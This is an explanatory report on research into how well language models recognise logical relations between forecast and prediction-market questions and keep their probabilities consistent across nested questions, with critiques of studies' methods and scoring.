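| At least | Wins by at least 5 points | Wins by at least 1 point |
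| At most | Wins by at most 1 point | Wins by at most 5 points |
| By a date | Resigns by 28 February | Resigns by 31 March |
| Through a date | Stays in office through 31 March | Stays in office through 28 February |
| A | A governor wins the nomination | A politician wins the nomination |
| No | No politician wins the nomination | No governor wins the nomination |
| Every | Every Democratic senator votes yes | Every first-term Democratic senator votes yes |
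| Largest | Idaho has the largest margin of any state | Idaho has the largest margin of any western state |

A model that has learned "the later deadline is easier" will get the resignation questions right and the staying-in-office questions wrong. Two reversals cancel out, so "it is false that no governor wins" implies "it is false that no politician wins".

Monotonicity has been a standard part of diagnostic tests for decades, according to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), and a 2019 dataset called MED tests only that. More recent evidence on the direction of inference comes from other kinds of test. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on whether one mathematical sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, a paper proves that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group (a kind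 of algebraic structure), which does not prove that all monopoles do. The first five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, all got this wrong by extending a claim about a subset to the whole set.

The ten models scored between 71% and 91% on all 279 pairs, and most did worst on the unrelated pairs. Llama 3 got about 95% of the implications and 97% of the contradictions right, but only 48% of the unrelated pairs. It labeled 35% of the unrelated pairs as contradictions, which would be false alarms in forecasting. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

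Models struggle with negation even when the inference is simple. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, mostly open ones, on 14,320 short problems with words such as "probably" and "might". Several of the inference patterns resemble constraints between forecasts, expressed in words instead of numbers. For example, if A implies B, then B is probable if A is probable, and A is probably false if B is probably false. They asked each question in several equivalent ways, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", and found that the choice of negation could change accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

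They also scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no". A model that always says "no" gets zero on this measure, however many "no" questions the test contains. Only nine of the 29 models did better than random guessing. The English wording may explain some of the errors, since "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the answer "yes" when the speaker expects agreement. But a checker that asks a model yes-or-no questions about implication could be affected by the same bias towards one answer.

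*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), an earlier study of 29 models, found basic fallacies in all of them. According to Hasan and colleagues, even GPT-4 contradicted itself, accepting denial of the consequent when the argument used "must" and rejecting it when the argument used "might".

A newer model, GPT-4o, had a similar problem with two equivalent rules: if something is obligatory, it is permitted, and if it is not permitted, it is not obligatory. In Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o accepted the negated version every time but the positive one in only 57% of problems. With a step-by-step prompt, it accepted each version 78% of the time. The wording of the test was partly responsible. Some problems expressed permission as "You can choose to", and GPT-4o reasonably took "You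 can choose to take care of your health" to mean that doing so was optional.

### Numbers, lists and dates

To nest "at least 5" inside "at least 1", a model has to know that 5 is greater than 1. Current models can do this, but comparisons are harder when the numbers are close or in different notations, such as 610 and 6 × 10². In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), GPT-4.1 was over 92% accurate on comparisons across notations, while the best of several open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 70%. Two of the weakest open models nearly always chose the second number, regardless of the values. Margin questions usually use one notation, so they should be easier than a pair such as "above $1.2 trillion" and "above $1,150 billion".

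Otherwise capable models sometimes misjudge whether an item belongs to a set, even when the prompt lists every member. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) uses questions as simple as whether the set of hearts, diamonds, clubs and spades contains "North", and reports more errors with larger sets. A forecast question about "any of the following 20 countries" could therefore be harder for models than it looks, though a model that can run code could check the list that way.

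To nest forecast questions by deadline, a model must compare dates and sometimes calculate them first. It can compare 28 February with 31 March directly, but it has to work out when a deadline such as "within 90 days of taking office" falls. *ChronoSense* (2025) tests comparison by asking whether one event's period precedes, overlaps or contains another's. The errors it lists include confusing start years with end years and arithmetic mistakes. Converting dates between calendars is much harder, and models in *SPAN* (2025) averaged 34.5% accuracy and did worse on future dates. However, few forecast questions require this conversion, and the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced.

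Tests of deadline calculation are more relevant. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, generated problems with a starting date, a period and an event a few days before or after the deadline. They chose awkward starting dates, such as 31 January and 29 February. The small model Gemma 4 E4B got 67% right when the period was in digits, 57% when it was in words and 47% when the wording was vague. Llama 3.1 8B got 63%, 40% and 23% in the same three conditions. The calculation was of the same kind each time, so much of the difficulty was in understanding the period.

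*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), another test of calendar reasoning, found that restating the rules in the prompt made models better at giving answers in the required format but did not reliably correct the dates. Without examples in the prompt, the GPT and Gemini models did better than the open models, but they got worse as the researchers added more examples.

### Believable conclusions

"All things with an engine need oil. Cars need oil. Therefore, cars have engines." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because things without engines might need oil too. People often accept such arguments because they already believe the conclusion, and they reject valid arguments whose conclusions seem false. Psychologists call this belief bias.

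A forecast checker could make the same mistake on questions about a safe state. If a Democrat wins Massachusetts, the margin will very likely be at least 5 points, so a model might accept that "a Democrat wins Massachusetts" implies "a Democrat wins Massachusetts by at least 5 points". It doesn't, because the Democrat could win narrowly.

The oil example comes from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025), which tested 14 models on 160 arguments. The paper measured belief bias by comparing accuracy on arguments whose validity matched the believability of the conclusion with accuracy on arguments where the two conflicted. The difference was less than 2 percentage points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6), but 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 28 for the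 "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next 80B.

The large differences are misleading because the groups contained very different proportions of valid and invalid arguments. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the matching group were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in the conflicting group. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even though its answers did not depend on the content.

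This explains the Qwen result almost completely. The Thinking model rejected 57% of the valid arguments and accepted almost none of the invalid ones. If it did so regardless of content, the difference between the groups would be about 30 points, close to the 28 that Poddar and colleagues report. The model was too reluctant to call arguments valid, and a forecast checker with the same tendency would miss relations.

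A test with equal groups avoids this. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one from a research competition, with 960 arguments balanced by validity and believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the competition's combined score as accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures the effect of content. Even an accurate system therefore loses points if its errors depend on how believable the arguments are.

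The best models, including the small reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, score almost perfectly on short arguments, which leaves little room for belief bias there. It is less clear whether reasoning is responsible. Poddar and colleagues found no significant difference between direct answers and a step-by-step prompt, but the step-by-step prompt also told models to reply with exactly one word, so most of them had little chance to write out any reasoning.

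*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias often survived when models wrote out their steps. In one example, a model accepted an invalid argument partly because birds are obviously not cows. Such steps can look logical even when they justify a conclusion the model would have given without them.

Some older benchmarks may reward belief bias. Many take their correct answers from people's judgments about what follows from a sentence, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model can score well on these by copying common human errors. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise strict implication.

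### From short problems to real criteria

A model can judge an argument about cars and oil correctly by ignoring what it knows about the world, but forecast questions require it to use some facts and ignore others. It needs to know that the law provides for 538 electoral votes to see that 270 is a majority, but it must not treat the usual Democratic landslide in Massachusetts as certain. Low belief bias in short arguments is a good sign, though it doesn't show that a model can tell these two kinds of fact apart.

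Real criteria also allow more outcomes than a three-line argument does, and even recent models have trouble keeping track of many possibilities. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of hard logic problems in Chinese, sorts models' wrong answers by cause. For each model, 50% to 64% of errors came from leaving out possibilities that the rules allowed or including ones they didn't, while only 12% to 26% came from misreading a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol left out possibilities about as often as it added impossible ones, but every other model left them out 2.4 to 3.6 times as often.

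If this pattern carries over to forecast questions, models should report too many implications. A model that overlooks the possibility that A resolves YES and B resolves NO will wrongly conclude that A implies B. A model that includes this outcome when it is impossible would miss a real implication.

A model can also interpret a difficult sentence correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025), Llama 70B correctly interpreted a sentence as "Taro is kinder than Jiro, or Taro is kinder than Saburo" but then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

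Zhyrko and colleagues found something similar with real legal rules, which are closer to resolution criteria than any of the puzzles above. They gave three versions of GPT-5.4 the text of British employment cases and the relevant law, and asked whether each claim had met its deadline. The law counts three months from an event, subtracts a day and pauses the clock during conciliation. In 6 of 21 responses, the verdict contradicted the model's own calculation, and each time the model said a late claim was on time. The largest version did this in two of its seven responses. The sample is small, but it suggests that a checker should compare a model's verdict with its working.

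Zhyrko and colleagues also tried a method in which a language model extracted only the dates and rules, and a program did the calculation. They created 427 variations on the cases by moving the starting date. Where both methods gave an answer, the program was right 90.2% of the time and direct answering 61.2%. But the program gave no answer in about a third of the cases, usually a sign that it had not identified the event from which to count time. When those cases were counted as errors, the program scored 60.4% and direct answering 64.6%.

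## How well do models find the relations between real market questions?

In the tests described so far, researchers gave a model a rule or an argument and asked what followed from it. On a real exchange, nobody says which questions are related, so a model has to find the few related pairs among thousands of unrelated ones. Researchers have tried this with questions from Polymarket, Kalshi and other exchanges, and their results vary widely. In one study, people accepted only 13 of the 374 relations sent to them for checking, while another reports a false-positive rate below 2%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a relation and how they checked it. Models do much better at the easier task of writing related questions from scratch.

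### Listing the possible combinations

Saguillo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open reasoning model from early 2025, a list of yes-or-no questions and asked for every combination of answers that could occur together. For "A Democrat wins Georgia" and "The Democrat wins Georgia by 3 to 4 points", a correct reply contains YES-YES, YES-NO and NO-NO. A program can infer from the missing NO-YES that the second question implies the first, and the prompt never asked the model to name that relation.

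Polymarket groups its questions into markets. Some markets have one question, and others have several, of which exactly one should resolve YES, such as a list of candidates for the same office. The multi-question markets gave the researchers problems with known answers, because a market with five candidates has exactly five valid combinations, one for each winner. They used 128 political markets that ended on election day, 5 November 2024. Four replies were not in a usable format, and 101 of the other 124 (81%) listed exactly the right combinations.

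That isn't a high score for such simple problems, although the prompt contained only the questions' titles and didn't say that exactly one had to resolve YES. The model had particular trouble with markets that had many questions, so for the next stage the researchers kept the four most traded questions in each large market and merged the rest into a fifth, "any other outcome".

They then looked for relations between markets, comparing only those with the same topic and end date. For election day, this left 305 markets and 46,360 pairs. The model received the questions from both markets together and had to list which combinations were possible. About 10% of its replies were unusable. It judged 40,057 pairs unrelated and 1,576 dependent, meaning at least one joint result was missing from its list.

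This method can easily produce false alarms. Two unrelated markets with five outcomes each have 25 possible joint results, and if the model omits one, the program detects a relation that doesn't exist. In the *HyperLogic* puzzles, most models left out possibilities more often than they added impossible ones. The DeepSeek model sometimes made the opposite error, getting stuck in a loop and listing every combination of yes and no answers. Ten questions have 1,024 such combinations, most of which give the same market several winners or none.

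### What happened to the 1,576 pairs

A program checked each of the 1,576 pairs against a strict definition of dependence, and the researchers then checked the survivors by hand. Saguillo and colleagues report these numbers:

| Stage | Two multi-outcome markets | One of each | Two single questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model found a dependence | 94 | 1,353 | 129 | 1,576 |
| Passed the program's check | 4 | 276 | 94 | 374 |
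| Passed the manual check | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

The totals add up, but the first column can't be right, because it shows 11 pairs of multi-outcome markets passing a manual check that only four reached. Perhaps the 4 and the 94 in the middle row were swapped. If so, 11 of 94 pairs of multi-outcome markets passed, along with 2 of the other 280, and the model did much better on pairs of multi-outcome markets than on pairs overall.

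Many of the rejected pairs were correlations, such as the swing-state example in the first section. In others, the model confused the popular vote with the electoral vote, or Senate elections with House elections. One example pairs New York's US Senate race with "NY-19 election: Riley (D) vs. Molinaro (R)". NY-19 is a House district, and its voters can choose a Democrat for one office and a Republican for the other. The researchers describe this error as confusing Senate elections with races between individual senators, so they seem to have misread the question too.

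Some of the model's apparent failures may have been reasonable readings of unclear titles. Eight multi-outcome markets accounted for 1,469 pairs that the researchers call invalid. These can't all be false relations, because only 1,447 of the pairs in the table's first row include a multi-outcome market. Many are probably replies that broke the rule of one winner per market. One of the eight markets is about how many states the forecasting site 538 will call correctly, and includes the questions "Will 538 call 46 states correctly?" and "Will 538 call 49 states correctly?". If calling 46 means calling at least 46, both can resolve YES, and a model that saw only the titles had no way to determine which reading was right.

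### Is 13 out of 374 a fair score?

Taken at face value, 13 out of 374 means that only 3.5% of the relations were real. That figure could be slightly too high, because the 13 include the disputed New York and Pennsylvania Senate pairs from the second section. Another pairs the number of Republican Senate seats with party control of the Senate. In a 50–50 split, the vice president's vote would decide control, so the seat count would not settle it unless the criteria covered that case.

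However, the strict definition requires matching groups of outcomes, which rules out most of the relations in the first section's table. For two single questions, only equivalent and complementary pairs qualify. One-way implications don't, and neither do pairs that are exclusive but not exhaustive, or the reverse.

A one-way implication could therefore be excluded in two ways. The program discarded the pair if the model listed the possible combinations correctly. If the model overstated the implication as an equivalence, the pair passed the program's check but failed the manual one. "A Democrat wins North Dakota" and "Kamala Harris wins a solid red state" may be an example of this overstatement. If we ignore the small chance that the Democrat is not Harris, the first implies the second, but the second does not imply the first because she could have won a different red state. A model that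 treated the questions as equivalent correctly recognized that they were related but misidentified the relation.

The storm markets show how much the definition can throw away. Outside the election-day group, the model compared 2,267 pairs and found only one dependence, between two markets on the number of named storms in a season. These are the joint results that the ranges allow:

| | Fewer than 11 | 11 to 14 | More than 14 |
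|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 16** | possible | possible | possible |
| **16 to 20** | impossible | impossible | possible |
| **21 to 25** | impossible | impossible | possible |
| **More than 25** | impossible | impossible | possible |

Half of the 12 joint results are impossible, which gives five one-way implications. "More than 25", "21 to 25" and "16 to 20" each imply "more than 14", while "fewer than 11" and "11 to 14" each imply "fewer than 16". The model was right that the markets were related, but none of these implications counts under the strict definition.

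The researchers were strict because they wanted pairs of markets on which a trader could make a guaranteed profit with the particular trades they were studying. But this strictness makes 3.5% a poor estimate of how often the model was right that two questions were related. A better estimate would also include any of the other 1,563 pairs that contained a one-way implication or exclusion, which the paper does not count.

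### What did the model miss?

The paper also gives no estimate of missed relations, since the researchers report no check of the 40,057 pairs that the model judged unrelated. Their own list of 13 suggests that there were some. Four of the markets on it can each express "a Republican wins the presidency":

- the market on the winning candidate
- the market on the winning margin in electoral votes
- the market on which party would control the presidency, Senate and House
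- the market on which parties would win the popular vote and the presidency

Four markets make six pairs, and all six should match because equivalence is transitive. If the Republican outcomes in the candidate market match those in the party-control market, and those match the Republican margins, then the Republican candidates match the margins too. The list includes only three of the six pairs. It also pairs the presidential winner market with the margin market for six swing states but not for Pennsylvania, even though Polymarket had both Pennsylvania markets.

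The cause may be the method rather than the model. Merging the less traded questions into "any other outcome" can destroy the match that Saguillo and colleagues were looking for, although they argue that it preserves the logical dependencies. Suppose the four most traded margins in a state are two Democratic and two Republican. "Any other margin" then includes wins by both parties, so no group of the five outcomes is equivalent to "a Democrat wins". Each Democratic margin still implies a Democratic win, but the strict definition doesn't count that implication.

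### Comparing questions across exchanges

Gebele and Matthes gave their models more to read. Where the information was available, the models saw each question's description, criteria, source and deadline. The study covered about 102,000 events on ten exchanges, where an event is a question or a group of questions with a shared subject. Comparing every event with every other would have meant billions of pairs, so they narrowed the search in four steps:

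1. A language model sorted the events into 20 categories. A program then kept pairs from different exchanges that were in the same category and open at the same time, which left about 10,000 candidates for each event.
2. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A program kept the 20 closest candidates for each event.
3. A language model read those candidates and removed the ones that were clearly incompatible.
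4. A second prompt compared the YES-regions of each remaining pair. The model answered 1 or 0 and gave a reason of two to five words.

The search found 6,709 equivalences and 6,421 one-way implications, which Gebele and Matthes call subset relations. About 6% of events had at least one relation to an event on another exchange.

The prompts for the last step set a looser standard than the definition of implication used here. The model had to ignore contrived scenarios and give questions the benefit of the doubt. If only one question specified what happens in an edge case, the model was to treat the two as compatible unless the omission made a realistic difference. It also had to ignore "alternate but standard data sources". This may explain why it missed the difference between the New York temperature markets, since Central Park and LaGuardia are both standard sites for measuring the city's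 temperature.

"Equivalent" also has a loose meaning in these prompts. A yes-or-no question about one candidate counts as equivalent to a market listing many candidates if that candidate is one of them. This makes sense for finding two places to bet on the same outcome, but checking probabilities would also require picking out the matching question within the larger market.

The 2% false-positive rate is therefore a score on a more forgiving test than the one the DeepSeek model faced:

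| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and Matthes |
|---|---|---|
| Markets compared | Within Polymarket | Between exchanges only |
| What the model read | Question titles | Descriptions, criteria, sources and deadlines |
| Relations accepted | Exact matches between groups of outcomes | Equivalence and one-way implication |
| Unlikely exceptions | Could disqualify a pair | Ignored if contrived |

The two main figures also measure different things. The figure of 13 out of 374 is the share of claimed relations that people accepted. A false-positive rate is normally the share of unrelated pairs that a method wrongly accepts. When almost every candidate pair is unrelated, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false relations than real ones. Gebele and Matthes do not say which pairs they used as the denominator.

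### Who checked the answers?

To test the whole process, one person labelled 1,000 of the candidate pairs, and agreement was "effectively perfect". This is little evidence of how well the method recognises relations. Gebele and Matthes's totals suggest that only about one candidate in 100 was a real relation, so on a random sample, always answering "unrelated" would match the annotator's labels about 99% of the time. They acknowledge in a footnote that this sample mainly tests for spurious matches.

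A second sample of 1,000 came from the harder decisions in the final stage. Here they report an agreement of 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so 0.94 is very high. But kappa compares two sets of labels, and only one person labelled this sample, so the other set presumably came from the model. If so, the score shows that the model and one person made similar decisions, but not that a second person would have agreed with either. If the annotator followed the same tolerant rules as the model, their agreement also doesn't show that the implications hold strictly.

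They also compared the stated criteria of supposedly equivalent markets and, where they could, how the markets had resolved. The temperature markets were the only exception they found. Comparing outcomes can catch gross errors, but it rarely exposes a difference that matters only in unusual circumstances. For example, two questions about the 2024 election can resolve the same way even though they would have resolved differently if the news networks had called the wrong winner.

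Their figures for recall, the share of real relations that a method finds, have a more serious limitation. They report that keeping the 20 closest candidates captured 99.9% of verified relations, but the model compared a pair in detail only if it was already in the top 20. A related question ranked 50th could not have become a verified relation, so missing it would not have lowered the score.

The ranks offer some indirect evidence that the search missed few relations by stopping at the top 20. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the relations found ranked below 16th, so relations had become very rare by the cut-off. This evidence is more convincing for questions with similar wording than for relations that need background knowledge. "Talarico wins" implies "A Democrat wins a statewide race in Texas in 2026", but other questions about Talarico could fill the top 20, and the search would then miss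 the relation.

The final comparison can also reject real relations. Gebele and Matthes write that most of the remaining errors were missed relations, often because a question had very specific criteria or left part of its scope unstated, but they don't give a rate. The study compared only questions on different exchanges, so it doesn't show how well the method would find nested questions on one exchange, such as Kalshi's questions about different temperatures on the same day.

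### Do related questions resolve or move together?

Human labels are slow to produce, so some researchers have tried using outcomes and prices instead. In *Semantic Trading*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) built an AI agent that grouped Polymarket questions by topic and proposed pairs whose outcomes were "very likely to be related". For each pair, the agent predicted whether the two questions would resolve the same way, and gave its confidence and a reason.

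In the December 2025 version, they ran the agent 30 times on questions for each month from April to July 2025. Its average accuracy, with all pairs pooled, was 62% for April, 61% for May, 73% for June and 51% for July. A prediction counted as correct if the pair resolved as the agent had said, which is a poor test of implication. "Wins by at least 5 points" implies "wins", but the two resolve differently if the candidate wins by 3. If the agent predicts "same" for two unrelated questions, it is scored as correct whenever both resolve NO.

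Such coincidences can be common. If 20% of questions resolve YES, two unrelated questions agree with probability

0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68

so a model that answered "same" for random pairs would score 68%. The accuracy tables give no comparison of this kind, and it's therefore unclear how much skill a score of 60% or 70% represents.

In one of its examples, the agent seems to have mistaken a plausible relation for a logical one. It paired "Will Trump increase tariffs on Canada before May?" with "Will Trump remove tariff on Canada before May?" and predicted with 95% confidence that they would resolve differently. It reasoned that if one resolved YES, the other "must logically be 'no'". But both would resolve YES if Trump raised tariffs in March and removed them in April, and both would resolve NO if he left them alone. Judging by the titles, the questions have no logical relation, although Capponi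 and colleagues call the pair a "near-textbook" case.

A same-or-different label also doesn't show which question implies the other. Capponi and colleagues note that many of the linked questions were about similar events with different deadlines. If a question with an end-of-April deadline resolves YES, the same question with an end-of-May deadline must also resolve YES. If the April question resolves NO, the May question could still resolve either way, so "same outcome" is then only a forecast.

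Their October 2026 version used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and questions from Kalshi. The model gave each proposed relation a sign: positive if the two prices should rise and fall together, negative if they should move in opposite directions. A worked example includes these four questions about President Trump, whose titles are shortened here:

| Question | Resolves YES if |
|---|---|
| Impeached? | The president has been impeached before 20 January 2029 |
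| Impeached and removed? | The president has been impeached and convicted by the Senate before that date |
| Resigns? | The president elected for the 2025–2029 term resigns |
| Leaves office? | Trump leaves office before 20 January 2029 |

Some of these questions clearly imply others. Impeachment and conviction implies impeachment. It also implies that Trump leaves office, because the Constitution removes a convicted president (and if the convicted president is his successor, Trump has already left). Resigning before the end of the term also implies leaving office. Impeachment alone doesn't, since the Senate can acquit. A positive sign would fit all of these pairs, including impeachment and leaving office, so the sign can't distinguish implication from correlation.

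To test the predicted directions of correlation, they compared price changes in the proposed pairs with those in matched control pairs. In the main three-hour comparison, the average correlation in the predicted direction was 0.045 for the proposed pairs and −0.026 for the controls, an advantage of 0.071. The average strength of correlation, ignoring direction, was almost the same, at 0.193 for the proposed pairs and 0.185 for the controls. They also tried 1,344 combinations of settings, and none of the results covering all eight months remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They call the comparisons exploratory.

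Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. News about Trump's health may move the price of "leaves office" but not the price of "impeached and removed", even though the second still implies the first. This version also left out pairs from the same Kalshi event, which include nested thresholds, so its test with a 2026 frontier model skipped some of the most straightforward implications on the exchange.

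*LLM as a Risk Manager* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead started with a statistical test that picked out pairs of Kalshi economics markets in which past prices in one helped to predict prices in the other. A language model then read the market descriptions and ranked the pairs by whether there was a plausible economic reason for the link. This raised the share of winning trades from 51.4% to 54.5%. The model's knowledge of economics seems to have helped a little, but a causal mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for implication. For example, winning an election by 5 points implies winning it but doesn't cause the win.

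None of these results shows how today's strongest models would do on Saguillo and colleagues' task. Newer models would probably get stuck in loops less often and mix up different elections less often. They would still need the resolution criteria, because reasoning can't recover a weather station or deadline that a question's title leaves out.

### Writing related questions instead

Some researchers avoid the search altogether by having a model write the related questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did this for 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of binary questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. They needed sets of related questions for a method that corrects inconsistent forecasts. For each original question, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its negation, for a nested series that included it, and for alternatives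 that would complete a set of which exactly one must resolve YES. A language model then judged whether each set had the intended relation:

| Type | Sets written | Sets approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 99.9% |
| Nested series | 1,587 | 1,562 | 98.4% |
| Exactly one YES | 404 | 369 | 91.3% |

The researchers then read 50 randomly chosen approved sets of each type and found no errors. This rules out error rates above about 6% for each type with 95% confidence. If a fraction p of approved sets were wrong, the chance of drawing 50 good ones would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when p = 5.82%.

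The audit is better evidence that the questions were sound than that the judge could find errors. If the 25 nested series the judge rejected were the only bad ones, about 1.6% of the series would have been wrong without any judge, and a random sample of 50 would have had no errors about 45% of the time. A judge that approved everything could easily have passed the same audit. The evidence is stronger for sets with exactly one YES, where the judge rejected nearly 9%. If those rejections were all correct, 50 unfiltered sets would have had no errors only about 1% of the time. The researchers did not report an audit of the rejected sets, so the judge may also have rejected some good ones.

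Writing related questions is easier than finding them among existing ones, mainly because the writer controls the criteria. To make a broader version of "Talarico wins by at least 5 points", a model can copy the whole question and change 5 to 1. The candidate, the certified count, the rounding rule and the treatment of a cancelled election stay the same, so the differences that broke nesting in the second section never arise. A model that compares two existing questions has to check each of these details, often in documents that different companies wrote for different purposes.

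A model writing a related question can also choose a simple relation, while a model looking for relations has to work with the questions the exchanges have listed. Of the 1,587 original questions, 1,344 came from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, where changing a threshold or a date often produces a nested question. Writing takes about one request per question, but comparing all 1,587 questions with each other would require checking more than 1.2 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated.

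Sets with exactly one YES were the hardest to write because they must also cover every outcome. For example, a set with "the Democrat wins" and "the Republican wins" must also account for independents and cancelled elections. A nested series can leave gaps and still be valid.

High scores for written questions therefore don't show that a model could find the same relations on an exchange. Yuan and colleagues' method takes the relations as given, and they suggest training a separate model to decide which existing questions are related and how.

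## Do models keep their probabilities in order across nested questions?

When models answer two nested questions in separate conversations, they often give the narrower one the higher probability. They make this error much less often when they can see the other questions. Reported error rates also depend on whether researchers count every such error or ignore small ones.

### Three measures of one mistake

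Suppose a forecaster gives "Talarico wins by at least 1 point" a probability of 40% and "Talarico wins by at least 5 points" a probability of 50%. The simplest measure of this reversal is the narrower question's probability minus the broader one's, or 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. It is easy to read, and it gives a 10-percentage-point reversal the same score anywhere on the probability scale.

A second measure is the profit that a Dutch book guarantees, as in the first section. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate it per unit staked, where the stake is the face value of the bets, not their price. Without such a limit, a bettor could double the profit by doubling the bets. With one dollar of face value to divide, the bettor buys half a YES share on "at least 1" for 20 cents and half a NO share on "at least 5" for 25 cents:

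| Result | YES on "at least 1" pays | NO on "at least 5" pays | Profit after paying 45 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talarico loses or wins by less than 1 point | $0 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Talarico wins by at least 1 point but less than 5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| Talarico wins by 5 points or more | $0.50 | $0 | $0.05 |

The guaranteed profit is 0.05, half the excess. Andrews and Sarkar show that if we make the forecasts consistent while keeping the largest change to any one of them as small as possible, that largest change equals the profit. Here, that means moving both forecasts to 45%, a change of 5 points each. In a longer nested series, the profit is half the largest reversal between any two questions, so a series with several 10-point reversals can score the same as a series with one.

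Paleka and colleagues use a third measure, based on an imaginary market whose prices change as people trade. A trader who moves a question's price from p to r gains log r − log p if it resolves YES and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it resolves NO, using natural logarithms. One of these is always a loss, so a trader who moves a single price risks losing. When the prices of two questions break a rule, moving both can produce a gain however the questions resolve.

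Let p be the forecaster's probability for the narrower question and q the lower probability for the broader one. The trader does best by moving both prices to the same value, r. The total gain is then

both resolve YES: 2 log r − log(pq)

both resolve NO: 2 log(1 − r) − log((1 − p)(1 − q))

Raising r increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the guaranteed gain is largest where the two are equal. That happens at

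r = √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

and putting this value into either line gives the score:

−2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

For 0.50 and 0.40, r is about 0.449 and the score is −2 log(0.4472 + 0.5477), or about 0.010. If Talarico wins by 3 points, the trader gains about 0.21, which doesn't lower the trader's guaranteed gain. Paleka and colleagues derive the formula for equivalent questions and calculate the score for implications numerically. The formula also holds for an implication whenever the forecaster puts the two probabilities in the wrong order. If the order is right, the score is zero.

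They count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or more, so this pair only just fails. Other pairs show how the three measures differ:

| Narrower | Broader | Excess | Profit per unit staked | Logarithmic score | Fails at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | Yes, just |
| 50% | 41% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.008 | No |
| 11% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.057 | Yes |
| 4% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.010 | Yes, just |
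| 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 | No |

The logarithmic score penalizes a reversal of a given size more heavily near 0% and 100% than in the middle. This makes some sense, since calling the narrower event four times as likely as the broader one is a serious mistake even if both are improbable. For small reversals, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the excess, so it is very small when the excess is only a percentage point or two. Paleka and colleagues wanted this tolerance because forecasts vary between runs, and an election model that gives 48% once and 50% the next time can still be useful.

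Their other measure tests for this kind of variation directly. It treats the probabilities as if a forecaster had simulated the world 400 times and counted how often each event happened, then checks whether the reversal is too large to be due to chance. It also fails a pair of forecasts at 50% and 40% and passes a pair at 50% and 41%.

### Testing implications that a model wrote

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) was an early test of this kind. It relied on the idea that people can see when two of a very capable system's answers conflict, even though they may be unable to judge whether either is right. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave inconsistent forecasts even for one-sentence questions and their negations. The study also checked whether a model's predictions for a series of future values rose or fell as they should.

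Paleka and colleagues built on this work, partly because the earlier study had used a different measure for each check, which made the results hard to combine. Most of those measures also depended only on the size of the violation, so probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation counted the same as 89% and 1%, because both totals are 10 points from 100%. On the logarithmic score, the second pair is more than five times as bad.

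The questions for the new test came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and models wrote others from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote a consequence of each question and, in a separate request, checked the pair. It was told to reject a pair if the questions were equivalent, if the implication needed an extra assumption, or if the second question was only a vaguer version of the first. One example of a pair to reject goes from "at least 50 percent of the world's population live in Asia by 2050" to Asia having at least 3 billion residents, which doesn't follow because nobody knows how large the world's population will be. An example of a pair to accept goes from an epidemic defined by 15 infections per 100,000 people to one defined by 10.

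Another of its accepted examples is the claim that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet. This is doubtful, because a computer on a closed office network can receive emails too. The same model both wrote and checked the pairs, so a gap it missed when writing a pair could easily get through the check and make a sound forecast look like a violation.

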